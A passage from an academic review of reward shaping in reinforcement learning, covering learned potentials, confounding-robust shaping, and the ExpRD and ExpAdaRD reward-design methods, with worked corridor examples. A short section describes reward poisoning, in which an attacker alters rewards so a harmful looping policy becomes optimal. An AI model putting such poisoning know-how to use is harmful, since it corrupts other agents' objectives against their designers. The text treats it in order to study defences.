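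One possible cause is a mismatch in discounting. The backup policy's costs are not discounted until a violation occurs, but the shaping term uses a discount factor below 1, so the shaping costs no longer cancel along a path. With a factor of 0.99, each step spent in a stage with a value of 5 lowers the total cost by 0.05, which creates an incentive to linger close to a violation. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the potential that helped has the same mismatch. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the simpler method's problems to the difficulty of balancing the penalty against the reward. The experiment covers one grid and one safety rule, for which the paper gives an automaton of 22 states in one place and 4 in another. It also shaped a safety cost, so it provides little evidence of how reward machines perform when they shape the task reward.

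### Using the learner's own estimates

A designer without a model can learn the potential during training. Grześ and Kudenko proposed a method for this in 2010. Adamczyk and colleagues note that much of the work on learned potentials is hierarchical, meaning it represents the task at more than one level of detail. In the 100-cell corridor, for instance, the learner could keep a second table with one value for each block and update it from the same steps. Information about the exit has to pass through only ten entries in this table, so it reaches the start much sooner than in the full table.

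The method of Adamczyk and colleagues doesn't need a second table. It uses the learner's current estimate of the state's value, multiplied by a scale η, as the potential:

Φ(s) = η maxₐ Q(s, a).

After each step, ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate towards r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a), where r is the reward it received. The new method moves it towards

r + γ(1 + η) maxₐ Q(s′, a) − η maxₐ Q(s, a).

This changes one line of code and requires no extra experience, but it gives the learner no new information. In the corridor, a value table that starts at zero stays at zero until the agent first finds the exit, and so does the potential. The method therefore can't help the agent find the first reward, though it can make value estimates reflect that reward sooner once the agent has found it.

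The potential depends on the learner's changing estimates, so the guarantee for potentials that follow a preset schedule does not cover it. Adamczyk and colleagues prove convergence directly for values stored in a table. They show that each update brings any two sets of estimates closer together if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ) / (1 + γ). The potential then converges to η / (1 + η) times V, and the optimal policy does not change.

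For positive scales, this range is so narrow that the proof covers only very weak shaping. With a discount of 0.9, η must be below about 0.053, and the potential ends up at less than 5% of V. With a discount of 0.99, the potential ends up at less than 0.5% of V.

In their experiments, Adamczyk and colleagues used much larger scales, from 0.5 to 10. They trained agents on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps, with five runs for each setting. A scale of about 2, well outside the proven range, gave the best overall score. They also compared the best scale for each game with the unshaped learner. This comparison favours shaping because they picked the best of six shaped settings after seeing the scores but had only one setting for the unshaped learner.

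A simple case suggests why a scale of 2 can still work. Suppose a state has a single action, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The target for its value is then 10 − 2V. If each update replaces the old estimate completely, the estimates start 0, 10, −10, 30, −50. If each update moves only a tenth of the way towards the target, they settle smoothly at 3.33. Small learning steps may therefore stabilise scales that the proof doesn't cover, though this has to be checked for each learner. Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between a shaping reward's adaptation speed and the learner's stability as an unresolved problem.

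### Values from other tasks and other policies

The circularity disappears if the designer solves some tasks to help with others. Konidaris and Barto did this by first training their rod-steering agent in small worlds. Zou and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into a meta-learning method that learns a potential across a set of related tasks. Solving the earlier tasks is worthwhile only if there are enough later ones and they are similar enough for the values to carry over.

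A potential can also come from behaviour that is far from optimal. Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, collected 10,000 steps from a randomly moving agent in a two-room world. They labelled each step with the reward at the end of its episode, discounted by the steps remaining, and trained a neural network to predict this label from what the agent saw and a picture of the goal. In the "smoothed" version, positive labels extended back up to 64 steps from the goal, while in the "raw" version only the step that reached the goal had one. They used the network's prediction as the potential and reduced its influence with every episode until it reached zero.

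In the corridor, an agent that moves left or right with equal probability has an expected return of 4.29 from A, 5.24 from B and 7.36 from C. These are poor estimates of V, but they are still informative because they rise towards the exit. If the designer uses them as the potential, moving right from A, B and C gives designed rewards of 0.43, 1.38 and 2.64 respectively, and moving left gives their negatives. In general, such a reward measures how much better it is to take an action and then behave randomly than to behave randomly from the start. Choosing actions by this reward improves on random behaviour, but the result need not be optimal.

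Hlynsson and Wiskott tested the shaping with two standard learning algorithms, ACKTR and PPO, averaging results over ten runs. They also used the network's internal features to preprocess the agent's input, which often helped more than the shaping. In the two-room world, raw shaping slowed ACKTR down and smoothed shaping did not help significantly. In a small room with a strip of lava, ACKTR learned fastest with the features alone, and Hlynsson and Wiskott suggest that a room with so few states doesn't need shaping.

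Raw shaping did help in a four-room world with random starting points and goals, where the same predictor was useful without retraining. The clearest gain was in the shortest episodes, which is a weaker result than a gain in average reward. The smoothed potential did worse there, possibly because the network predicted high rewards in some corners and drew the agent into them. This explanation fits the error formula above, since a local peak, unlike a uniform error, misleads the agent.

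### Learning from a log with hidden causes

Often the designer has records of another agent or a person doing the task. Values estimated from these records can be badly wrong because of confounding, which occurs when something missing from the records influenced both the demonstrator's actions and their outcomes.

For example, suppose a plant operator chooses between two valves, and the reward is always between 0 and 10. In the log, the operator opened valve X 80% of the time, for an average reward of 6, and valve Y 20% of the time, for an average of 9. But the operator could hear the pump, and the log does not record sound. Perhaps Y works well only when the pump makes a certain noise, and gives 0 otherwise. A controller that cannot hear the pump and always opens Y would then average 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. Or perhaps Y would have given 10 every time the operator chose X, for an average of 0.2 ×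 9 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.8. A longer log without sound would not show which of these is true.

Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use the optimistic end of this range. Their upper bound V̄ on the optimal value satisfies

V̄(s) = maxₓ [P(x|s)(R(s, x) + γE[V̄(s′)]) + (1 − P(x|s))(b + γ maxₛ′ V̄(s′))].

Here P(x|s) is how often the demonstrator chose action x in state s, R(s, x) is the average reward that followed in the log, and b is the highest possible reward. The formula uses the logged results for the times the demonstrator chose x, and assumes that at all other times x would have earned the highest reward and led to the best state. With no later steps, the bound is 6.8 for valve X and 9.8 for valve Y, so the state's bound is 9.8. Rarely chosen actions get the loosest bounds, and the maximum tends to select those actions,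 so V̄ can be far above V.

The proof assumes that rewards have a known upper limit and that the log covers every action in every state. It also assumes that the hidden cause is drawn afresh at each step. Robot control has continuous states and actions, so the exact formula is impractical there, and Juliani and colleagues approximate it as follows:

1. They fit one model to the demonstrator's choice of actions and another to how each action changes the state.
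2. They train a neural network to estimate the bound, averaging over the demonstrator's actions instead of taking the maximum. For the action not taken, they use the highest reward in the log and a plausible nearby state, not the best state anywhere.
3. They use the network's output as the potential for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control.

After these changes, the network's output may no longer be an upper bound. The shaping is still potential-based, so it leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and a bad estimate only lengthens training. Juliani and colleagues chose SAC over PPO because PPO usually learns from the sum of rewards over several steps. The potentials of the intermediate states cancel in that sum, leaving only those of the first and last states, and much of the guidance is lost. The same cancellation may have weakened the shaping in Hlynsson and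 Wiskott's experiments with PPO.

Juliani and colleagues created hidden causes in 18 variants of six simulated robot tasks by removing some sensor readings, such as a joint angle, from both the log and the learner's input. A joint angle carries over from one step to the next, so these tests go beyond the case that the proof covers. The table gives each method's best return as a multiple of what unshaped SAC reached with the same readings missing.

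| Method | Mean over 18 tasks | Median |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without shaping | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Potential from conservative Q-learning, which learns cautious values from the log | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Potential from T-REX, which infers a reward from the demonstrations | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Potential from the causal bound | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| SAC with memory, no shaping | 1.93 | 0.89 |

The causal bound was the only potential that did better on average than no shaping. Much of its mean gain comes from one task, a hopping robot without four of its velocity readings, where the return rose from 372 to 1,442 with a standard deviation slightly larger than the return itself. Without this task, the mean falls to about 1.14. The median gain of 9% is probably a better guide than the mean. Each task had only five runs, and many of the individual differences are smaller than the spread between runs.

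Giving the learner a memory, so that it can infer missing readings from earlier ones, worked far better than the causal bound on a few tasks. On one version of the simulated cheetah it scored 7,957, compared with 2,055 for the causal bound. But it failed on the four-legged robot and did worse than plain SAC on more than half of the tasks. A designer who has logged data but whose learner lacks some sensors should probably test both approaches.

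The bound helped most when the missing reading strongly affected the reward. For the hopping robot without its thigh angle, the bound raised the return from 1,450 to 2,762. When the robot lost all of its angle readings, no method, including the bound, produced a useful policy. In one variant of the four-legged robot, the bound reduced the return from 3,750 to 2,963. Expert data gave the best results, but potentials from mediocre or simple demonstrations still improved on the unshaped learner.

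### Choosing the scale and the offset

A potential can have the right shape but the wrong scale. Suppose a designer doubles V in the corridor, so that C has a potential of 20. Leaving from C now gives an immediate reward of 10 − 20 = −10, while turning back gives 0.9 × 18 − 20 = −3.8. The task reward no longer makes up for the drop in potential at the exit. In C, turning back gives the higher immediate reward at any scale above about 1.23, although leaving still has the higher long-run value. Juliani and colleagues found that their potentials worked best with a scale of 1 or less.

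Müller and Kudenko's finding that a constant offset can improve shaping is harder to understand from the theory, since an offset contains no information about the task. One explanation involves the learner's initial estimates. Suppose these are zero, and the designer subtracts 10 from V in every cell but leaves the exit at zero. The potentials become −1.9, −1 and 0. Walking into the wall in A then gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−1.9) + 1.9 = 0.19. A greedy learner that tries this first will prefer it to moving right, which still has an estimate of zero, and will keep walking into the wall until random exploration interrupts it.

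Adding 10 to V has the opposite effect. Walking into the wall now gives −1.81, so the learner soon tries the other direction. But leaving from C also gives an immediate −10, and after trying it once, the learner may wander the corridor for a long time before its other estimates fall enough for the exit to look best again. A useful offset therefore depends on the learner's initial estimates as well as the task. If terminal potentials stay at zero, a designer can try several scales and offsets without changing the optimal policies, but each combination requires its own training run.

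## Designing sparse, readable rewards when the task is already solved

Shaping with the optimal value function as the potential makes learning very easy, but it attaches a reward to almost every action in every state. In a building of a thousand cells with four actions each, that can mean four thousand different numbers, too many to check by eye. In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues proposed giving up some of this ease of learning for a reward that is zero in most states. They call a reward explicable if it is both informative and sparse, and they use sparseness as a proxy for ease of interpretation. Their method, ExpRD, looks for the most informative reward with a fixed limit on the number of rewarded states.

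The teacher has already solved the task and supplies its states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor, reward, and optimal policies with their action values. ExpRD assumes that the task reward is nonzero only in certain states, called goal states. The teacher sets a limit on the size of any reward and a budget, which is the number of states besides the goal states that may have rewards. The teacher may also change the rewards in the goal states. In the corridor, C is the goal state, so a budget of one allows rewards in C and in either A or B.

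### Keeping the task's solution

The teacher first picks one or more of the task's optimal policies as targets. The corridor has only one, which always moves right. Let π be a target policy, R′ the designed reward, and Q′(s, a) the value under R′ of taking action a once and then following π. ExpRD accepts R′ only if it satisfies two conditions:

Q′(s, a) = R′(s, a) + γE[Q′(s′, π(s′))]

Q′(s, π(s)) ≥ Q′(s, a) + m(s) for every wrong action a

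The first condition just defines Q′. In the second, a wrong action is any action that is not optimal for the task, and m(s) is the smallest optimality gap among the wrong actions in s. The Q′ value of the target's action must therefore exceed that of every wrong action by at least m(s). The corridor has one wrong action per cell, moving left, so the margins are the gaps of that action, which are 0.81 in A, 1.71 in B and 1.9 in C.

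The harmful bonus of 2 for entering B fails this test because it makes turning back from C worth more than leaving. Some harmless rewards also fail, such as the earlier bonus of 1 for moving right in A or B. With that bonus, "right" is worth only 1 more than "left" in every cell, which is too little in B and C. The condition is stricter than policy invariance in excluding such rewards, but looser when a task has two equally good routes. The teacher may then reward one route and make the other suboptimal, while potential-based shaping would keep both optimal.

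Devidze and colleagues state that under these conditions, every policy that is optimal for the designed reward is also optimal for the task. Ties can break this guarantee if the teacher uses only one target policy. Suppose the agent can get from B to C by walking or running, with the same effect, and the target policy walks. The teacher adds a reward of 5 for running. Running is not a wrong action, so the second condition does not restrict it, and the values in that condition assume that the agent walks from B. Both conditions hold, but an agent that runs to C, steps back and runs again earns 5 on every second move. This is worth 5 / 0.19 = 26.3 from B, so the agent never leaves the loop.

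Including the running policy among the targets exposes the problem, because turning back from C is then worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6. But the number of optimal policies can be enormous, so it takes less computation to require that no action at all has a higher Q′ than the target's action. The informativeness score, described next, gives the teacher no reason to add a reward like the one for running, but it does not rule one out.

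### Scoring informativeness

ExpRD scores a reward function by how soon its effects become visible. The h-step gap δₕ(s, a) is how much reward the agent loses if it takes action a in state s instead of the target policy's action, then follows the target policy. The gap counts only the immediate reward and the rewards from the next h steps. At h = 0, it is the difference between the two actions' immediate rewards.

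For each wrong action, ExpRD compares this gap with the action's full optimality gap under the task reward. If δₕ is at least as large, the action scores 0. Otherwise it scores minus the shortfall. The total is

I(R′) = −Σ max(0, gap(s, a) − δₕ(s, a)),

where the sum runs over all states, their wrong actions, a chosen set of horizons and the target policies. The function inside the sum is called the hinge loss, and the best possible score is 0. Shaping with the optimal value function reaches it at every horizon. Under that reward, the target's actions earn 0 on average, so following the target after the first step adds nothing, and the gap is already complete in the first reward.

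At horizon 0, the corridor's task reward is the same for both moves in each of A and B, so it falls short of the required difference by 0.81 in A and 1.71 in B. In C, the immediate difference is 10, above the required 1.9.

| Designed reward | Shortfall in A | Shortfall in B | Shortfall in C | Score | Rewarded cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.81 | 1.71 | 0 | −2.52 | C |
| Task reward and −0.81 for "left" in A | 0 | 1.71 | 0 | −1.71 | A, C |
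| Task reward and −1.71 for "left" in B | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 | B, C |
| Shaping with V as the potential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A, B, C |

With a budget of one, the teacher should choose B. The penalty there also satisfies the conditions. An agent that always moves right never incurs it, so the values of the three cells stay at 8.1, 9 and 10. Moving left from B is now worth −1.71 + 7.29 = 5.58, so moving right leads by 3.42, more than the required 1.71. The leads in A and C stay at exactly 0.81 and 1.9.

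A bonus of 1.71 for moving right in B would produce the same score but fail in C. It would raise the value of B to 10.71, which would make turning back from C worth 9.64 and shrink the lead of "right" there to 0.36. The teacher could fix this by adding a penalty of at least 1.54 for moving left in C. This two-part design scores the same as the single penalty, so a designer who wants the simpler one needs another rule to choose between them.

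At longer horizons, a reward in one cell can also help in neighbouring cells. Suppose the teacher scores horizons 0 and 1 together. The task reward then scores −3.33, because A still lacks guidance at horizon 1. The best rewards in B are now 0.9 for moving right and −0.81 for moving left, with −0.81 for moving left in C to keep the conditions satisfied. An agent in A that looks two rewards ahead then finds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the right and nothing to the left, which is exactly the gap it needs. The score rises to −0.81, whereas rewarding A instead would give −1.71. At horizon 2, the task reward already scores 0 in this short corridor, so including that horizon would not affect the choice.

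### Choosing which states to reward

Once the teacher has fixed the set of rewarded states, standard solvers can find the globally optimal rewards, because the conditions are linear and the score is concave. The target policy does not change with the reward, so every δₕ is a weighted sum of the individual rewards. A solution always exists because the task reward itself satisfies the conditions.

Choosing the set is harder. A grid of 49 cells with one goal and a budget of five has 1,712,304 possible sets. ExpRD uses a greedy search instead:

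1. Start with only the goal states.
2. Try adding each remaining state in turn, and solve for the best rewards each time.
3. Keep the state that gives the highest score, and repeat until the budget runs out.

For the same grid, this takes 48 + 47 + 46 + 45 + 44 = 230 solves. In the corridor, the search picks B first and then A. If the teacher has prior knowledge about useful subgoals, ExpRD can add a weighted score for the chosen set. The search is fully automatic when the weight is zero, and prior knowledge alone determines which states are chosen when the weight is extremely large.

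A greedy search can miss combinations that work only together. Devidze and colleagues bound the possible loss for a version of the score that subtracts a multiple of the sum of squared rewards. Let f be the improvement over rewarding only the goal states. Then

f(greedy set) ≥ (1 − e^(−ρ)) f(best set), with ρ = κ(m/M) · u² / (c² + u²).

The score's curvature must lie between the constants m and M for sparse rewards. At the best reward for any given set of states, the gradient with respect to the rewards must have length at most c over the states in the set and at least u for each state left out. The constant κ measures how much room these conditions leave for adding a reward in a new state.

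The proof compares the benefit of adding several states at once with the sum of the benefits of adding each one alone. If g² is the squared gradient over the new states, the lower limit on curvature implies that the joint benefit is at most (c² + g²) / 2m. The upper limit implies that the separate benefits add up to at least κg² / 2M. The sum of the separate benefits is therefore at least ρ times the joint benefit. A 2018 result by Elenberg and colleagues turns this bound into the guarantee for greedy search.

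Since ρ cannot exceed 1, the theorem's guarantee is never more than 63% of the best improvement. At ρ = 0.1 the guarantee is less than 10%, so a designer needs an estimate of ρ before relying on it. The hinge loss also has a corner where its slope jumps, which violates the upper limit on curvature, so strictly speaking the theorem requires a smoothed version of the score.

Computation time limits the method sooner. Devidze timed single solves on a laptop for a chain of states, varying the number of actions. With 175 states, a solve took 6.42 seconds on average in one setting and 102.22 seconds in another. A budget of five would require 860 such solves. Run one after another, they would take about an hour and a half at the lower average and a full day at the higher one.

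### Grouping states in larger tasks

For larger tasks, the teacher can solve the same kind of grouped model that designers use to compute potentials, with rewards and transitions averaged within each group. ExpRD then designs a reward for the groups, and every state receives the reward of its group. If the states in a group differ by at most ε_R in their rewards and ε_T in their chances of reaching each group, summed over groups, then the best policy under the resulting reward loses at most

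2ε_R / (1 − γ)² + γε_T R_max / (2(1 − γ)³)

of the task's return, where R_max is the limit on rewards. This bound is very loose. With a discount of 0.95, an R_max of 10 and no differences in reward, ε_T would have to be below about 0.000026 to keep the loss under 1.

The proof also assumes that spreading each transition evenly over the states of the group it reaches would hardly change the dynamics. Ordinary movement violates this assumption. In a corridor divided into blocks of ten cells, a step leads to one particular cell, whereas spreading it evenly would make every cell in the block equally likely. The L1 distance between these two distributions is 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. Evidence that grouping works in practice therefore has to come from experiments.

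### Four rooms, and a key on a line

Devidze and colleagues first tested ExpRD on a 7-by-7 grid divided into four rooms, with the goal in the top right corner. Moving right from the goal cell gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The discount was 0.95, and 10% of moves were replaced by a different move chosen at random. They trained an ordinary Q-learning agent on each designed reward, in episodes of at most 50 steps, but evaluated it on the task reward, averaged over 40 runs.

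For comparison, they also wrote a reward by hand. It covered the four "gates" between rooms and the centre of one room, and gave 1 for a best action and −1 for any other. For another baseline, they solved the task with this reward and used the resulting values as a potential. The table gives the scores and the number of episodes the learner needed to reach a given share of the total expected reward, both from Devidze's thesis.

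| Designed reward | Rewarded cells | Score | Episodes to 25% | Episodes to 75% | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1 | −0.1557 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Hand-crafted, five extra cells | 6 | −0.1122 | 1,010 | Never | Never |
| ExpRD, the same five cells | 6 | −0.1070 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |
| ExpRD, three cells from the search | 4 | −0.0842 | 177 | 474 | 1,514 |
| ExpRD, five cells from the search | 6 | −0.0709 | 37 | 280 | 822 |
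| ExpRD, no limit | 49 | 0 | 9 | 48 | 90 |
| Potential from the hand-crafted reward | 49 | −0.0797 | 35 | 79 | 146 |
| Potential from the task's own values | 49 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 |

With five cells chosen by the search, ExpRD cut the number of episodes needed to reach 95% by a factor of 25. This speedup is the strongest evidence for the method, because the reward is still zero in 43 of the 49 cells. However, learning with this sparse reward took many more episodes than learning with potential-based shaping. The best potential needed 15 episodes, and even the one derived from the faulty hand-crafted reward needed only 146.

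The hand-crafted reward changed which actions were optimal. In the worst cell, the action it favored had an optimality gap of 4.84 under the task reward. One likely cause is a loop like the one in the corridor. Ignoring random moves, an agent that repeatedly crosses a gate and steps back earns 1 on every second move, for a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.95²) = 10.3, more than the 10 for finishing. Devidze checked the optimal policies of the ExpRD rewards in the same way and found no loss, although ExpRD had used only one target policy.

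Using the same five cells, ExpRD removed the error but needed 14,252 episodes to reach 95%, not much better than the task reward alone. The automatic search did far better with the same number of cells. It also chose gates, though it had no information about the rooms. Because the two sets overlap, the comparison does not show which cells made the difference, but it does suggest that the obvious subgoals may not be the most useful places for rewards.

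The informativeness score only roughly predicts learning speed. The potential from the hand-crafted reward scored worse than ExpRD's five cells but was more than five times faster to reach 95%. Two rewards with a perfect score needed 15 and 90 episodes. The probable reason is that the potential makes all optimal values zero, the usual starting values in a Q-learner's table, while the score doesn't depend on where the learner starts.

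These scores also come from a variant of the formula that averages over states and horizons (1, 4, 8, 16 and 32) and counts only the wrong action with the smallest shortfall in each state. A state can therefore score perfectly even if the reward separates only one of its wrong actions from the right one. With several wrong actions, this variant may not be concave, so the proof that solvers find the best rewards does not cover it. Devidze tried five other variants, including some that sum over all wrong actions, and two other sets of horizons, and reports that the designed rewards remained effective.

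In the second task, the agent moved along a line from 0 to 1 in steps of about 0.075. It had to pick up a key between 0.1 and 0.2 and carry it to a goal between 0.9 and 1. The teacher divided the line into 20 segments and grouped states by segment and by whether the agent had the key, giving 40 groups. The learner used 200 states. It failed to learn from the task reward but learned well from the ExpRD reward, which had a budget of five and included a large bonus for picking up the key in the right place.

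The same reward worked for a learner with 400 states. It also helped a neural network trained with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm, though somewhat less, averaged over 20 runs. Devidze warns that policy invariance may not hold with a neural network. Still, the result supports designing a reward once in a coarse model and giving it to different learners. A potential computed from the same coarse model also helped all three learners, so the reason to prefer ExpRD here is again that its reward is sparse.

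### Roots in policy teaching and reward poisoning

ExpRD's conditions come from work with a different purpose. In 2008, Zhang and Parkes framed "policy teaching" as an optimisation problem of choosing rewards that make another agent adopt a chosen policy. Ma and colleagues in 2019, and Rakhsha and colleagues in 2020 and 2021, studied the same problem as reward poisoning, where an attacker looks for the smallest change to the reward that makes a harmful policy optimal. Three of ExpRD's four authors, Devidze, Radanovic and Singla, also worked on the papers with Rakhsha.

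Suppose an attacker wants the agent in the corridor to move back and forth between B and C forever. The attacker can do this by raising the reward for moving left in C by just over 1.9, the optimality gap of that move. Attackers and teachers can use the same kind of inequality because both need their chosen policy, whether harmful or right, to earn more reward than the alternatives.

ExpRD changes the objective from altering the reward as little as possible, which is the attacker's aim, to maximising informativeness. Devidze points out that making a policy optimal does not determine how fast an agent will converge to it. ExpRD also adds the limit on rewarded states, so the problem requires a search over sets of states rather than a single solve. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) also treat reward design as an optimisation problem, because rewards with the same optimal behaviour can differ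 in how quickly agents learn from them.

Devidze and colleagues suggest that sparse rewards could help defend against poisoning because people can check them more easily. The corridor supports this. Under the sparse design with a penalty in B, the attack puts a reward of 1.91 where there should be a zero. Under shaping with V, the same attack changes an entry from −1.9 to 0.01, which looks harmless because the remaining entries are zeros and small penalties. Someone who knows only roughly what the rewards should be is more likely to notice the 1.91 than the 0.01.

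### Why shape a task that is already solved?

ExpRD's teacher could give a software agent the optimal policy instead of designing rewards. Devidze and colleagues respond to this objection by noting that the learner may be a person, such as a pupil learning to program, whom the teacher can guide only by awarding points. They also mention robot tasks that engineers specify through subgoals or logical rules, where the form of the specification restricts which rewards are possible.

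This reply is convincing for human learners, but all the learners in the experiments were algorithms. For these, the objection still holds unless the designer has a reason to train them anyway, for example because the solved model is coarser than the real task. This was true in the experiment on the line, which is the strongest argument for using ExpRD with software agents.

Devidze and colleagues note that a teacher with only approximate values can use them in the conditions in place of exact ones. But if the teacher has the corridor's values reversed and believes that A is worth the most, moving right becomes a "wrong" action, and the conditions require moving left to be better. Potential-based shaping avoids this risk, where the reversed potential only slowed the agent's learning. ExpRD therefore needs a teacher who can at least divide actions correctly into right and wrong.

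### Is a sparse reward a readable one?

ExpRD measures sparseness by the number of states in which at least one action has a nonzero reward. This count is easy to optimise but captures only part of what makes a reward readable. With four actions per state, six rewarded states can still have 24 different reward values. A penalty of 1 for every step is easy to understand, but it would get the worst possible score under ExpRD's measure because it is nonzero in every state.

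A person can also read every entry of a sparse reward and still misjudge its effect. In the example with two ways of reaching C, the reward has two nonzero entries, 5 for running towards the exit and 10 for leaving. Both seem sensible, but the best policy never leaves. The agent adds up rewards along its whole path, so checking entries one at a time can miss a loop. A sparse reward has fewer entries to check, but ruling out loops still requires a calculation like the one in ExpRD's conditions.

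The designs provide some support for the proxy. A person would recognise the gates between rooms and picking up the key as milestones, and the search found them although they were not specified in advance. But a reward that a researcher finds easy to explain may not help a pupil learn. Devidze tested only reinforcement learning agents and lists studies with human learners as future work. One proposal is to compare trainees on surgical simulators who receive readable rewards with those who receive dense or all-or-nothing ones. Such a study could also test whether people learn faster with few rewards, which the Q-learning results cannot show.

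Other researchers have used structure instead of sparseness to make rewards readable. Bewley and Lécué (2022) use human feedback to build a reward in the form of a tree. Each branching point tests a condition, such as whether the agent has the key, and each endpoint gives a reward. A short tree can cover thousands of states and still be easy to follow. Devidze classes such rewards as interpretable but notes that structure alone does not guarantee policy invariance or maximum informativeness.

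The two approaches can be combined. Requiring all states at the same leaf of a given tree to share the same rewards adds only linear conditions. A solver could therefore still find the most informative reward of that form, if one exists that meets ExpRD's other conditions. Devidze's later adaptive method uses a tree in this way for the key task. The thesis also proposes temporal logic, which would let a teacher write a rule such as "charge the battery before reaching the goal" and derive the reward from it.

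## Adapting the designed reward to the learner's current policy

ExpRD designs one reward before training starts, so the design cannot depend on what the learner already does well. With a budget of one extra cell in the corridor, it penalises moving left in B by 1.71. Suppose a learner enters at A and always moves right in B and C, but moves right in A only one time in five. It takes seven steps on average to leave, compared with three for the best policy, and all the extra steps are in A. The penalty never applies because the learner never moves left in B. If the learner always moved left in A, it would never reach B, so no reward there could affect its learning.

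*Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) proposed ExpAdaRD, in which the teacher repeatedly looks at the learner's policy and designs a new reward to suit it. As in ExpRD, the teacher knows how the task works and has a target policy with its action values.

### Scoring a reward by the learner's next update

Ideally, the teacher would score a reward by how good the learner becomes after training on it. Devidze and colleagues measure how good a policy π is by

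J(π) = Σₛ μ_T(s) Σₐ π(a|s) A(s, a).

Here μ_T(s) is how often the target policy visits state s, with later visits discounted. The advantage A(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s minus the value of following the target policy from s. If the target policy is optimal, the advantage is the negative of the optimality gap, and the best possible J is 0. The learner above loses return only in state A, where it moves left 80% of the time, so its J is 0.8 × (−0.81) ≈ −0.65.

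This gives a two-level problem. At the outer level, the teacher chooses the reward that makes J highest after the learner's next update, and the inner level is the update itself. To solve it directly, the teacher would have to know the learner's algorithm and run an update for every candidate reward.

Devidze and colleagues avoid this by analysing a simple learner that takes one small policy-gradient step. The learner stores a number for each action in each state and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax rule. The reward affects the stored numbers, and the numbers affect J, so the chain rule gives the effect of the reward on J as a product of the two. The resulting score is

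I_h(R′) = Σₛ μ_T(s) μ_L(s) Σₐ π(a|s)² [A(s, a) − Ā(s)] A′_h(s, a),

where μ_L(s) is how often the learner visits s, and Ā(s) is the average advantage of the actions it takes there. A′_h(s, a) is the action's h-step advantage under the designed reward, or how much more reward the learner collects over a few steps by taking a first than by following its own policy throughout. ExpRD's gap assumes that the learner follows the target policy after the first action, whereas this one assumes that it carries on as before. A reward scores well if it favours actions that are better than the learner's usual choice, in states that both policies visit.

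In practice, Devidze and colleagues count only the immediate reward in A′_h. For the corridor, where p is the learner's probability of moving right, each cell then contributes

2 μ_T μ_L p²(1 − p)² × gap × (reward for "right" − reward for "left").

The table gives everything in this product except the last bracket, which is the part the teacher controls.

| Learner | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
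|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random in every cell | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Moves right 20% of the time in A, always in B and C | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves right 1% of the time in A, at random in B and C | 0.002 | 0.021 | 0.009 |

For the random learner, B is the best cell for the extra reward, as it was in ExpRD. For the learner that has trouble only in A, all the weight moves to A.

The last row shows a weakness. This learner is almost completely stuck in A, yet B gets about fourteen times as much weight. The factor p²(1 − p)² is close to zero whenever the learner is nearly certain of its choice, right or wrong. A softmax policy that is nearly certain hardly changes in one small step, so a reward in A would barely increase J after a single update. Because the teacher considers the effect of only one update, it puts the reward in B, which this learner seldom reaches.

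### Which rewards the teacher may choose

ExpAdaRD requires every action's advantage, computed with the target policy's values, to be no higher under the designed reward than under the task reward. This sets a separate limit for each action, whereas ExpRD uses one margin per state. The limit also applies to actions that are as good as the target's, so it rules out the earlier bonus of 5 for running from B to C. If the target policy is optimal for the task, it stays optimal under the designed reward, and every policy that is optimal under the designed reward is also optimal for the task.

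The teacher can also require all states in a group to have the same reward for each action. In a grid of rooms, Devidze and colleagues used nine blocks of 3 by 3 cells and a separate group for the goal cell. With ten groups and four actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The goal needs its own group because the task reward is nonzero only there. This keeps the task reward among the allowed rewards, so the teacher's problem always has a solution.

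For a task with a key, Devidze and colleagues used a small tree that tests whether the agent has the key and whether it is at the key or the goal. Five of the tree's nodes carry rewards, with one value for each of three actions, which gives 15 values in total. A teacher could also use logical rules that divide the states and actions into groups. In all these cases, the teacher chooses the groups in advance. Devidze and colleagues leave learning the groups automatically to future work.

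### One round in the corridor

Suppose the teacher may use rewards between −10 and 10 in C and one other cell, and the learner is the one that moves right 20% of the time in A. One round goes as follows:

1. The teacher observes the learner's policy and visits, and computes the weights 0.15, 0 and 0.
2. The teacher solves for the reward with the highest score. It sets the reward for moving left in A to −10 and leaves the task reward unchanged elsewhere. A bonus for moving right in A isn't allowed, because it would make returning from B more attractive, and the lead of "right" in B is already at its minimum of 1.71.
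3. The learner updates its policy. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a policy-gradient step that counts only immediate rewards, its probability of moving right in A rises from 20% to 44%, and J rises from −0.65 to −0.45.

With ExpRD's penalty in B, the same update would leave the probability at 20%.

The teacher chose the largest penalty available because the score keeps rising in proportion to the difference in rewards. ExpRD's score stops rising once the gap is large enough. Adaptive rewards therefore tend to be large, and the limit on reward size matters more than in ExpRD.

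### A speed guarantee for a greedy learner

Devidze and colleagues also analysed a simplified case in which the only constraint is a limit on reward size. The learner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward and breaks ties at random. They state that the learner will adopt the target's best actions after a number of rounds that grows at most linearly with the number of actions. The number of states does not matter, because the teacher can correct the learner's behaviour in all of them at once.

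For example, suppose a state has four actions with gaps of 0, 1, 2 and 9, and the learner starts by choosing among them equally. The average gap is 3, so the teacher gives the lowest reward to the action with a gap of 9 and the highest reward to the others. The learner stops choosing that action, which lowers the average gap to 1. The teacher then penalises the action with a gap of 2, and in the third round the one with a gap of 1.

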